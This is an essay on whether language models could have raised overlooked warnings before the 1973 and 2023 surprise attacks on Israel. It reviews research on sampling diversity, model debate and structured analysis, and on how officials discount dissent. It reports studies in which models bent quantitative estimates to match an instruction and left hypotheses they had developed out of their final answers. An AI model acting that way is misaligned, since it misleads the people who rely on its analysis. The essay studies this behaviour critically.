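A model could easily have suggested the limited crossing, since the idea takes one sentence to state and American estimators had already considered commando raids into Sinai. It could probably also have argued for the idea, since Sadat's diplomacy had failed and his missiles could protect the bridges without bombers.

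The same model might then put the probability of a limited crossing at 3 percent, with nothing to support the figure. If mobilising is justified above 2 percent, as in the earlier example, whether to call up the reserves depends on whether the probability is 1 or 3 percent. A defensible figure needs a base rate and a likelihood ratio for each report. Researchers designed most of the available methods to get models to name hypotheses, and have mostly measured how well the methods do that.

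### Repeated sampling

The simplest method is to ask the same question many times and look for answers that differ. If a model gives the minority answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model states a view in 10 percent of its answers, a user who samples ten answers has about a 65 percent chance of seeing it. If post-training has cut that rate to 1.2 percent, the chance falls to about 12 percent. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the view, the user needs 29 answers in the first case and about 245 in the second. Someone then has to read all 245 and decide whether the minority view is a neglected hypothesis or a mistake.

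Raising the temperature can restore a minority view when the answer is a single word. If post-training has squared the base model's odds between two one-word answers, a temperature of 2 exactly reverses this and brings the minority view back to 10 percent. But an explanation of Egypt's intentions runs to hundreds of words, and a higher temperature flattens the probabilities for every one of them, not just the words that determine which view is stated.

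Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this problem in 14 models. They found that probability piles up on a few valid continuations of a text, followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid ones. A higher temperature moves probability out of the peak, but much of it goes to the invalid continuations. Cutting off the tail removes valid continuations as well. Larger models did only slightly better. (Another model judged which continuations were valid, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's.)

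They also prove that such losses compound over a long text. For example, if a cutoff keeps 90 percent of the valid continuations at each of 20 points, only about 12 percent of the valid texts can still be generated. Some models' outputs are so concentrated that sampling reveals almost no alternatives. When asked to name a random city in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

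### Asking for several answers at once

Asking for a list works better than asking for one answer at a time because a model is very unlikely to write a list that repeats one item ten times. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two approaches on travel destinations. Asking for one destination at a time put nearly all the weight on very few places, at both a low and a normal temperature. A single request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 different destinations.

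Zhang and colleagues, who traced the narrowing of models' answers to raters' taste for familiar text, developed this kind of request into a method called Verbalized Sampling. It has three steps:

1. Ask for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability.
2. Tell the model to sample them from the full distribution, or only from its tails, so that each response has a probability below, say, 10 percent.
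3. Lower that threshold to get more unusual responses.

The proposed explanation is that a post-trained model still gives the most typical reply to any request. If asked to "tell me a joke about coffee", it gives one particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of answers resembling the one in the pretraining text.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. In one 70-billion-parameter model, after training on preferences, it kept about 67 percent of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept 24 percent. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, it produced more of them and almost never gave a wrong one. Larger models gained more from it.

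It is less clear that asking for probabilities improves much on asking for a plain list. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities, scored 3.01. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, and Verbalized Sampling did somewhat better. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for every possible answer, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent coverage with the plain request and 87.2 percent with Verbalized Sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

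None of these tests used forecasts or intelligence questions. Still, asking a model once for ten explanations of Egypt's build-up, including some that most experts would reject, would have had a much better chance of producing the limited-crossing explanation than asking ten separate times for the most likely one.

Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that Zhang and colleagues checked the probabilities attached to such a list against how often each answer occurs in a body of text, not against how often an event happens. That standard is right for a sample of state names, but if it were applied to Egypt, the perfect figure for a limited crossing would be the share of writers who expected one. A reader who took that 2 percent for the chance of war would repeat the consensus of 1973. The threshold in the prompt also distorts the figure. If the user demands answers with a probability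 below 10 percent, the model will put the limited crossing below 10 percent, whatever the reports contain.

An analyst can also look for alternatives by changing the assumptions behind an answer. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that presents each answer to an open question as the result of a series of explicit choices that the user can change. For Egypt, one choice might be what Sadat wants from a war. Changing it from "victory" to "negotiations" leads fairly directly to the limited crossing, and shows which assumption the reassuring estimate depended on. The evidence for the system is slight. Fifteen people used it to work on philosophy, poetry or guidance for how an AI should answer controversial requests, and reported that it helped them explore the possible answers.

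### Assigning a model to dissent

An agency can instruct a model to argue against the official estimate, a job that Israel gave to a devil's advocate unit after 1973. This should produce a fuller case than a list of hypotheses would, but the instruction could also change the model's own estimates.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured this with invented data in which hospital mergers raised prices by an average of 4.17 percent by the end of the period. A competent but simple analysis would have found about 2 percent. They gave the data to 14 models that could run code, with one of three instructions: determine the effect of a merger, show that hospitals raised prices, or show that they did not. Most models analysed the data 30 times under each instruction.

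Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all produced much smaller estimates of the effect when told to show that prices had not risen. The estimates often shifted most for the models that were most accurate under the neutral instruction. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst knows more defensible ways to analyse the same data, and so can more easily reach the answer somebody wants.

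Allen and Peterson measured the size of the effect, which should be the same whoever is asking. The models may have taken "I want to show" as a request for advocacy, and a devil's advocate is supposed to select favourable evidence, but that should not change the size of the effect. If models treat reports of troop movements in the same way, a model told to argue that war is coming should not also estimate the probability of war. A separate run of the model could do that, given the raw reports and the finished argument but not the instruction to dissent.

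### Debate among models

In a debate, several models, or copies of one model, exchange arguments before giving final answers. This is meant to let a good minority argument persuade the others, or at least survive. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether groups of models preserve disagreement as human groups do.

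The test used records of people solving the Wason card task in small online groups. Players see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the even number. Shao created one agent for each participant in 100 groups, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

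The fairest comparison covers the 45 groups where everyone posted at least one message. Of these human groups, 51.1 percent ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2 percent of the chat-mode groups and 95.6 percent of the reasoning-mode groups. The gap was wider across all 100 groups, but partly because about a fifth of the people never posted, so their original answers stayed on record.

Agreement was a poor sign that an answer was right. On the familiar version of the task, 84 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on the correct cards and 12 percent on wrong ones. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. Nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74 percent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

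When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87 to 31 percent, so discussion had produced most of it. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 percent. Those agents had started from different people's answers and reached the same conclusion separately, presumably because they were copies of one model. Their unanimity was therefore little stronger as evidence than one agent's answer.

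Shao used one main model and a puzzle with a provably correct solution, but nobody in September 1973 could have proved what Sadat would do. A second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people on the puzzle, but Shao reports too little agreement on a subjective task. Agents debating Egypt's intentions might therefore agree too much or too little. An agency can avoid losing dissent by recording every agent's answer before the discussion begins and reporting those answers beside the final one. If three agents first predict an exercise and one predicts a limited crossing, the reader should know that, even if all four end up predicting an exercise.

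### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer developed *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) at the CIA to stop analysts from picking a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists the hypotheses, including unpopular ones, and then the evidence, including things that are absent. Taking one item of evidence at a time, the analyst marks whether it fits or conflicts with each hypothesis. The analyst then discards items that fit every hypothesis and ranks the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts highest.

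A small matrix for 5 October 1973 might look like this:

| Evidence | Exercise | Diplomatic pressure | All-out war | Limited crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt moves reservists and ammunition to the canal | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Egypt lacks long-range bombers | fits | fits | conflicts | fits |
| Syria masses its army at the same time | conflicts | fits | fits | fits |
| Soviet families fly home | conflicts | conflicts | fits | fits |
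| Number of conflicts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The canal reports probably made up most of the file, but they do not help to choose between the hypotheses. The row about bombers is more useful, because the shortage of bombers that reassured Israeli analysts conflicts only with an all-out war. Nobody filling in the matrix would have noticed this without a column for the limited crossing.

The limited-crossing hypothesis has no conflicts in the table, but this supports it less than it seems to. A secret plan hidden behind an exercise fits almost any evidence, and it would have had few conflicts in a quiet month too. The marks are also open to dispute. An analyst who thought the Soviets feared an Israeli strike could have marked the last row "fits" for every hypothesis, which would have left diplomatic pressure with no conflicts either. Anyone choosing four rows today also does so with hindsight.

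ACH ranks hypotheses but gives no probabilities. Getting those means replacing each mark with an estimate of how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, then multiplying along the row and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. With invented numbers, and assuming that the two signs are independent under each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance that Syria masses too | Chance that Soviet families leave | Result |
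|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 60% | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Diplomatic pressure | 35% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| All-out war | 1% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Limited crossing | 4% | 80% | 50% | 46% |

The 1 percent for all-out war already allows for the missing bombers. The two kinds of war together come to 58 percent. If the analyst leaves out the limited crossing and recalculates, the probability of war is only 21 percent, because the limited crossing's share is divided among the other three hypotheses. Naming an alternative can therefore change the estimate a great deal, even if it starts at 4 percent.

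A model can fill in such a table in seconds. The table is more useful than a bare "58 percent" because a sceptical officer can object to a particular number, such as the 5 percent chance that Soviet families would leave during an exercise, and see how changing it affects the result. Without the evacuation, the probability of war in the same table is 12 percent.

### Structured techniques in HypoArena

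In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether techniques of this kind improve the hypotheses that models propose. Their benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer failures and safety investigations. To create the cases, they had a model remove the conclusions from experts' finished documents, such as accident reports, while keeping the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses with supporting evidence or a plan for testing them. Another model compared the proposals in pairs, and these comparisons determined each model's rating, which started at 1,500. The resulting ranking agreed closely with that of human experts.

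Each model worked through the cases twice, once answering directly and once with the option of using 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts that Heuer co-wrote. The techniques included ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology, so the results measure the effect of the whole set, not of ACH alone.

The techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60. Kimi's share of comparisons won rose from 12 to 21 percent, while Claude's fell from 72 to 57 percent. A model's strength without the techniques barely predicted whether they would help it (rank correlation −0.10).

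The effect of the techniques also seems to have depended on the type of case. With them, 12 of the 15 models did better in safety investigations, where they could submit any number of hypotheses, but 13 did worse in biomedicine, where they could submit only one. This may be because methods for comparing alternatives help less when the final answer can include only one.

Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' intermediate work. In several cases a model had developed a wide range of possibilities but submitted only a narrow selection. They call this *candidate compression* and mention it as one possible reason for the losses, but they didn't count how often it happened. It would be a serious fault for an intelligence agency, because a model could include the limited crossing in its working and omit it from its report. The agency could prevent this by keeping the intermediate list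 and requiring a reason for every hypothesis the model drops.

None of the cases is a warning of war. Safety investigations come closest, because they also start from incomplete records and several possible causes, but an accident has already happened and nobody staged it to mislead the investigators. Hypotheses taken from the experts' documents were rated anonymously and came fourth overall, behind those of three models. The ratings measure whether hypotheses are well grounded, distinct and useful, not whether they turn out to be true. A high rating therefore shows that a model can name and argue for alternatives, but it is little evidence that the model can weigh them.

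### Whether dissent on demand carries information

The main objection to telling a model to dissent is that it will always dissent. Zeira's red parrot predicted war every day, and a model told to argue that war is coming would do so every fortnight. If the dissent always appears whether or not war is coming, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of war.

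This is true of the fact that the model dissented, but it may not be true of the quality of the model's case, which could vary with the evidence. A lawyer who defends every client still has better arguments for some than for others. Suppose a separate judge rates the model's case for war as strong before 60 percent of attacks and in 20 percent of quiet periods. A strong rating then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 5 percent chance of war to about 14 percent.

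The reply fails if the model can make anything sound convincing. If the judge rates its case as strong before 95 percent of attacks and in 90 percent of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 and the estimate barely moves. A model that argues more skilfully can therefore be less informative. Allen and Peterson's results make this a real concern, since the most accurate models were often the most swayed by an instruction. But they kept the data the same, so they did not test whether the models' arguments for a conclusion would weaken as the data contradicted it more strongly.

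Jhang's experiment offers some support for the reply. It used 240 everyday situations, each with a hypothesis, one new fact that made the hypothesis more likely and another that made it less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but rain is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In all 15 set-ups, the models' stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. So the models respond to evidence, at least when nobody has assigned them a side. The data don't show whether the probabilities moved by the right amount, because the people who labelled the facts recorded only whether each one made the hypothesis more or less likely.

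Jhang also found that introducing the new fact with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but in several set-ups the phrase also made models move in the wrong direction more often. This is a problem for intelligence work, where nearly every fact comes from someone's report. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers rarer in every set-up, but in some it also weakened the response to the evidence, by as much as 13.7 points.

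To test the reply directly, experimenters could give a model the same order to dissent with many dossiers, some from before attacks and some from false alarms such as May 1973. They would then have the model argue for peace from each dossier. The judge, without knowing the date or the outcome, would rate both cases, and the case for war should lead by more when the dossier comes from before a real attack. The experimenters could also remove one important report, such as that of the Soviet evacuation, and repeat the test. If the case for war scored just as well without it, the score would depend on the writing, not the evidence. Nobody appears to have run such a test on warnings of war.

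Dissent that nobody requested avoids the objection. An agency could ask a model the same neutral question 100 times every fortnight and record the share of answers that expect an attack. A rise from 10 to 25 percent would be much larger than expected from chance, since the sampling error on 10 percent is about 3 points. Such a change would show that the new reports had affected the model's answers, although the share itself would not be the probability of war. The method works badly for a view that post-training has reduced to 1.2 percent of answers, because that view would appear only about once in each batch.

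Naming a hypothesis can be useful even if the dissent itself has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it changes which reports people look for. An officer who expects only an all-out war will count bombers, while one who is also considering a limited crossing will ask about bridging equipment, the range of the missiles on the canal bank and how far the Egyptian army plans to advance. Marwan had already told the Mossad how far the army planned to advance.

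## Whether decision-makers would believe a contrarian output

Raising the possibility of a limited crossing would have helped in 1973 only if the idea had reached someone who could call up the reserves and that person had acted on it. A *contrarian output*, meaning a model's answer that contradicts its users' view, would also have to reach someone with the authority to act and lead them to do so. Some of Israel's human warnings in 1973 and 2023 never got past the writer's immediate superiors, while others reached the prime minister or every senior commander but changed very little.

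### Warnings that never reached the top

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov kept track of Egyptian units for the intelligence department of Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Sinai. On 1 and 3 October 1973, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers on Egypt's preparations for war. Gedalia fully accepted the concept and disregarded the papers.

Northern Command's intelligence department also concluded that the enemy was getting ready to fight, based on Syrian reinforcements, and the navy's concluded the same from changes in the Egyptian fleet. Their assessments did not reach the heads of Military Intelligence either. Neither department saw the most secret reports, and nobody had told Northern Command's intelligence officer about King Hussein's visit to Golda Meir. This may have helped them, because they judged the forces in front of them without the Egyptian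 material from which the concept came.

At headquarters too, five of the research department's six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria thought on 5 October that war was certain or highly likely. Ministers and generals did not know this, because they received and trusted a single estimate that called war improbable and left out the analysts' warning. Elazar, the chief of staff, later maintained that he would have mobilised sooner if he had seen more of the information.

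Another warning arrived that afternoon, 22 hours before the war, and also went unheeded. Gilboa, in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, blames an entrenched conception and the lack of regular discussion between the head of Military Intelligence and the chief of staff.

Half a century later, Israeli intelligence failed to pass a warning about Hamas up the chain of command in much the same way. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 reported that battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli communities across the border. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote her judgement that this was "a plan designed to start a war". Several colleagues agreed with her, but a senior intelligence officer replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary" and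 that analysts had to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic.

Shortly before the attack, a sergeant known as V, apparently the same person, emailed the intelligence chief of the army's Gaza Division and other senior officers. She connected the drills with Jericho Wall, Israel's name for a Hamas attack plan it had obtained, and wrote that Hamas forces had now practised it. According to Lawfare, Israeli news outlets later reported that Unit 8200 had also collected details of training to take up to 250 hostages.

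Soldiers who watched the Gaza border through cameras saw the same preparations and reported drone flights along the fence, attacks on a mock tank and people studying the ground with maps. In one case, their superiors told them that the people at the fence were farmers. In another, a senior commander threatened a sentry with court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

### Warnings that leaders received and discounted

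Hussein gave his warning of 25 September 1973 to Meir in person. The head of the Mossad was in the room, and Zusia Keniezer of the Jordan desk listened from another room. Meir telephoned Dayan around midnight, and the next day Dayan discussed the warning with Zeira and Shalev. They dismissed it because Hussein had given no date and they thought the Arab armies were too weak to attack. Brookings recounts that when Keniezer told Shalev the king's message meant war with both Egypt and Syria, Shalev called him an alarmist and refused to listen.

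Hussein's warning still had some effect. Dayan thought war unlikely, but he visited the Golan Heights on 26 September and ordered tank reinforcements there. Azar Gat credits these tanks with helping to save the Golan. Dayan could send them without believing Hussein, as long as he thought the danger justified sending a brigade.

Ashraf Marwan's message was the only warning of 1973 that led to a general mobilisation. He met the head of the Mossad in London late on 5 October, and by early morning a summary had gone to Meir's military secretary. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* gives the text in translation. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99 percent. When asked about the logic of starting a war then, he said it made no sense. He thus agreed with the analysts that war was a bad idea for Egypt but rejected their conclusion that Egypt would not attack.

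Even Marwan's message did not persuade everybody. Minutes translated in CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) show Meir meeting her advisers at 8:05 on the morning of the war. Elazar called the message authentic and asked for 200,000 reservists. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, because a full call-up might look as if Israel were starting the war. Zeira still doubted that Sadat would attack. Meir chose the larger call-up less than six hours before the war began.

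### The devil's advocate unit

To end Military Intelligence's monopoly on assessment, the Agranat Commission recommended stronger analysis at the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the regional commands, and a mechanism for criticism inside Military Intelligence. Shlomo Gazit, who replaced Zeira, set up a small review department to argue against accepted assessments. Israelis usually call it the devil's advocate unit, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be true". Since the mid-1980s, its head, a colonel, has reported directly to the director of Military Intelligence, not to the head of research. A research chief therefore cannot block the unit's papers as Gedalia blocked Siman-Tov's.

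In 2008 the unit's head said its alternative assessments had proved right against the prevailing view in few cases. One concerned Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000. Intelligence assessments had predicted a disaster on the northern border, but the unit made the more reassuring prediction that Hezbollah would keep the border fairly quiet, which it mostly did until 2006.

We should expect a unit that examines unlikely scenarios to have a low success rate. If it argued for hypotheses that each had a 5 percent chance of being true, it would be right about one time in twenty even if it did its job perfectly. A reader who remembered the nineteen failures might reasonably pay little attention to the next paper, and so overlook a correct one.

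The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Channel 12, reports that the unit's head sent notes to all senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September 2023. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the Palestinian Authority, its rival, was recovering and Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia. He repeated this argument at an annual assessment session on the 26th and at a meeting with the head of Military Intelligence the next day. The belief that Hamas was deterred persisted after all four warnings.

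This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, after the attack, so he may have remembered his warning as sharper than it was, though the notes themselves could settle that. It is also unclear how his readers took the notes. He calls the argument his "central claim", which suggests that he believed it, but a reader in September knew that disagreeing was his job. Readers learn little from assigned dissent unless its quality varies with the evidence, and the format of a devil's advocate paper doesn't show whether the writer believes the argument or was only told to make it. Readers of a model told to dissent would have the same difficulty, and they couldn't resolve it by asking the model in private what it really thought.

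His argument and the sergeant's also complemented each other. His, as The Times of Israel reports it, explained why Hamas might want a war but did not mention the drills. The sergeant's evidence showed that Hamas was practising a particular attack, but a sceptic could say that Hamas had no reason to carry it out. An officer who read both papers would have seen a possible motive for Hamas to attack and a plan it was rehearsing. A language model could have compared the papers in seconds, but it would have needed permission to read both, and people on one desk often lack permission to read another desk's papers.

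### Why readers discount a warning

Readers may discount a warning for reasons that have little to do with its content:

- the *standing* of whoever gives it
- *earlier false alarms* from the same source or about the same danger
- the *cost* of acting on it
- its *conflict with a theory* on which they have staked their reputations

Several of these usually apply at once. The sergeant had low rank and contradicted a theory that her superiors held, so we cannot tell from her case which mattered more. The colonel had rank, direct access and an official duty to disagree, yet his notes were no more effective than her email. Low standing can therefore keep a warning from reaching the top, but higher standing is not enough to make the warning effective.

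### The standing of a machine

Hanauer and Connell find that a rigid hierarchy in Military Intelligence led officials to stifle dissent, especially from female sentries and analysts. Those prejudices apply less to a warning from a language model. The model also has no promotion to lose, and commanders can't threaten it with court-martial. But somebody still has to ask the model the question and forward the answer. If that person is a sergeant, the answer may get no further than her email did, unless the system sends it to several levels of command at once.

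A model would also lack Marwan's standing, which came from having met the Egyptian president, handling Egyptian documents and being able to report things that Israeli analysts did not know. A model that predicts war from the agency's own reports adds no new fact, so Zeira could fairly have objected that his analysts had already read and explained those reports. The objection would not be decisive, because the analysts' mistakes were in their explanations. To overcome it, a model would have to show which explanation fails. "War: 58 percent" gives an official no argument to answer, so the output would need to include a specific reason, such as "an exercise does not explain why Soviet families are leaving."

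Military leaders sometimes trust machines too much. The barrier around Gaza cost $1.5 billion and relied on sensors to detect any crossing, but Hamas cut their power or destroyed them at the start of the attack. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports another case. Major General Roni Numa, who is investigating the army's handling of the Jericho Wall plan, said this summer that he was "very shocked" to find that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

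Neither tool had to produce output that contradicted a general. The sensors reassured officers as long as no alarm sounded, and officers could interpret the software's words as they liked. Their trust in these tools is poor evidence that they would have trusted a program whose output contradicted their theory of Hamas.

### Earlier false alarms

According to Ynet, Marwan's warning in the spring of 1973 led the army to raise its alert level for nothing. He had reported that Algerian and Libyan aircraft were moving to Egypt, so this false alarm fitted the concept. Sadat's own threats had also lost credibility. By mid-1973, Israel knew almost all of the Arab war plans, but its analysts did not think the Arabs were serious, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*.

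Some discount after a false alarm is correct, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Take the base rate of 1.4 percent for an Egyptian attack in an ordinary fortnight, and a source who warns before 90 percent of attacks and in 10 percent of quiet fortnights. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of war to about 11 percent. If the official trusts the 10 percent figure as much as if it came from ten quiet fortnights, one more false alarm raises it to 2 in 11, or 18 percent:

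| False alarms since the source gained that record | Likelihood ratio of the next warning | Probability of war after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 11% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 5% |
| 15 | 1.4 | just under 2% |

In the earlier example, mobilising was justified if the probability of attack was above 2 percent. On these invented figures, it would take fifteen consecutive false alarms to justify ignoring the source. One false alarm in May might explain why Israeli leaders wanted more evidence in October, but it does not explain treating the danger as negligible.

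A model could make the problem of false alarms much worse by producing more assessments. Keniezer watched one country. A model that assessed twenty pairs of hostile states every fortnight would make 520 assessments a year, and even at a false alarm rate of 2 percent it would produce about ten false alarms annually. Nearly every month, officials would receive a warning of a war that did not happen, and they might well dismiss a warning about one region because of false alarms about another. The remedy is to keep a separate record for each region and to report changes in probability, so that ministers aren't told "the model predicts war" when the probability has risen from 1 to 4 percent.

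### The cost of acting

A model can't make mobilisation cheaper, and the expense matters even to officials who take a warning seriously. Dayan and Elazar both did so on the morning of the war, yet they differed by about 140,000 over how many reservists to call up. An official who dreads the consequences of acting also has a motive to doubt the warning, and may not notice that dread is making it seem less credible.

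But a contrarian output could also suggest steps smaller than mobilisation, as Marwan's message did. He said Israel might thwart the attack by publishing enough of the plan to show that it knew and was prepared, and the head of the Mossad proposed considering this. Publicity might have failed or exposed the source, but it would have cost far less than mobilising. A minister who thought a 10 percent chance of war was too low to justify mobilisation could still have agreed to a press report.

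Israeli commanders faced a similar choice the night before the Hamas attack. About six hours before it began, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones, which would give them better communications inside Israel. The chief of staff and senior officers discussed this and judged that it was another exercise, because Hamas had activated such cards during earlier ones. They left the forces on the border as they were.

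An exercise may have been the most likely explanation given what the officers knew. But Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, a battalion commander who fought that morning, said that one hour's notice would have let him alert the local security squads, close the roads and have his soldiers equipped and outside. If the harm from waking the border units for a night is a thousandth of the loss it might avert, waking them is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.1 percent. The officers could have woken the units while still believing it was an exercise.

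### Theories with careers attached

Any source is hardest to believe when it contradicts an established theory. In September 2023 the commander of the Gaza Division asked for an analysis of border security, which reported that six Hamas battalions were holding weekly drills. The division's intelligence officer played this down, stressed how much Hamas gained economically from calm, and concluded that Hamas would keep the peace. He had the evidence but interpreted it to fit the theory. Hanauer and Connell add that politicians from several parties held the same theory, so an officer who rejected it would also have been rejecting government policy.

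A model has no career that depends on the theory. A general might find it less embarrassing to change his mind after a model's warning, because he would not have to concede a point to a rival officer. But he could ignore software without social consequences, whereas Keniezer could argue with Shalev in a corridor, and the head of the devil's advocate unit could ask to speak again the next day.

A more serious weakness is that staff who dislike the model's first answer can ask again, whereas a stubborn officer's paper stays the same however often a superior reads it. Staff can reword the question, add the official estimate to the prompt, or tell the model that an expert disagrees. The experiments by Tang and Lin and by Allen and Peterson suggest that the model would often change its answer in response. A contrarian output could therefore be lost before any decision-maker saw it, even if nobody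 meant to suppress it.

The same findings give a sceptical minister good reason to ask what instruction produced an answer. The agency should be able to respond with the complete record of prompts and replies, including those it did not use. If eight of ten neutral runs predicted war and staff forwarded one of the other two, a later commission of inquiry should be able to see that.

### Testing how officials react

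An agency could run a war game to measure how its officials treat such a warning. Every player would receive the same dossiers, each with a one-page argument that an attack was coming. The organisers would tell one group that a sergeant wrote the arguments, another that the devil's advocate unit did, and a third that a language model did. Half the dossiers should come from real attacks and half from false alarms, because a group that believes every warning has not shown good judgement. The organisers should record which measures the players order as well as whether they say they believe the arguments.

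The choice of players would limit the conclusions. A game with students or paid volunteers can show whether the label "AI" changes how people weigh an argument. But these players have not assured a cabinet in April that war was very unlikely, and they will not face bereaved families if they are wrong. Serving officers are closer to the real case, but even they know that their decision will not take any reservists away from work. A game is therefore better at testing how the standing of a warning's source affects decisions than at testing the effects of mobilisation costs or career risks. Organisers could introduce some of the missing pressure by making each player sign and defend a forecast in an early round, before sending the contrary warning.

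### When officials believe a warning that is wrong

A contrarian output can also do harm if decision-makers believe it. Marwan's warning gave the correct day of the attack but the wrong hour. His message put the attack "towards evening", and Military Intelligence told the army to expect war at 18:00. The attack came at about 14:00. The Agranat Commission found that this second error further shortened the time between the call-up and the first shots, and disrupted the deployment of the regular forces, especially along the canal.

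According to Brookings, Marwan made the mistake because he did not know the exact time. He had learned that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya, knew from the war plan that an attack would follow within a day, and took the hour from an older version of the timetable. The inference was sensible, but the telegram includes it alongside things he had seen or heard directly, without marking it as a guess.

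Language models are especially prone to this mixture because they can write inferences and reported facts in the same confident tone. They can also supply details without a source. Marwan's telegram listed the number of bridges, the trucks that carried them, and the aircraft that would bomb each target. Such detail makes a message sound well informed, but each added item makes it more likely that something in the message is wrong. If ten details are each 90 percent likely to be right and are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 percent. A useful warning from a model would cite the report behind each detail and mark the rest as inference. Marwan did some of this, noting that he still doubted the Syrians would attack on time.

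An organization can also overcorrect after a mistake. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin a peace process, Military Intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. The suspicion that Egypt was hiding an attack had become widely held after 1973, and a model trained on the assessments of those years would probably have repeated it. Before the visit, the contrarian output would have been that Sadat was sincere.

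Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon is an example that had worse consequences. Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, expected a short war to remake the country with the help of its Christian militias. The Mossad by then had a role in assessment, as the Agranat Commission had wanted, but it also handled relations with those militias and tended to adopt their view. The later inquiry found that the director of Military Intelligence had "stepped aside" from his duty to assess the danger of a massacre because he did not want to clash with Sharon and the Mossad. Israel had two assessments available, but Military Intelligence did not voice its own. An agency that buys a second model to check the first should expect something similar if the second has access to the first one's answer.

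### A published track record

A source can gain credibility by being right, as Zeira did in May 1973. But wars are too rare to provide much of a record. There were three alerts in the 33 months before October 1973, and at that rate a model would take more than four years to raise five alarms. A model whose alarms were followed by war one time in five would be extremely valuable, yet it would have a 33 percent chance of being wrong five times in a row. A much poorer model, right one time in 25, would have an 82 percent chance. Five straight failures are therefore only about 2.5 times as likely from the poorer model, which is hardly enough to tell the two apart.

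Mobilisation muddies the record further, because a warning that leads to a successful deterrent goes down as a false alarm.

A model can build a record faster by forecasting smaller events that precede wars, such as whether Egypt will call up reservists this month or whether bridging equipment will return to its depots. These questions resolve often enough that an agency could score hundreds of them a year. Skill at them does not guarantee skill at predicting war, as the results on average forecasting scores showed, but a model that failed at them would deserve little trust on the larger question. Developers also replace their models every few months, so each new version needs its own record, and testing it on old crises is subject to hindsight contamination.

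### A duty to reply in writing

Even if superiors had to answer dissent in writing, their replies could be worthless. Sergeant V did get a response, the word "imaginary", but it committed its author to nothing and gave her no way to show that he was wrong.

In another case, in 2023, officials came close to testing their theory. A source in Gaza gave the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, a tip about a coming attack, and officials reasoned that they would receive more intelligence if the plan neared execution. But nobody was assigned to look for that intelligence, and the tip did not go up the chain of command. Likewise, after officials dismissed Jericho Wall as aspirational, no one told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was putting it into practice. Israel was also collecting less intelligence. Unit 8200 had stopped covering Gaza at night and on weekends in 2021, and had given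 up listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies as a waste of effort. The attack began early on a Saturday, and some of the dead attackers carried handheld radios.

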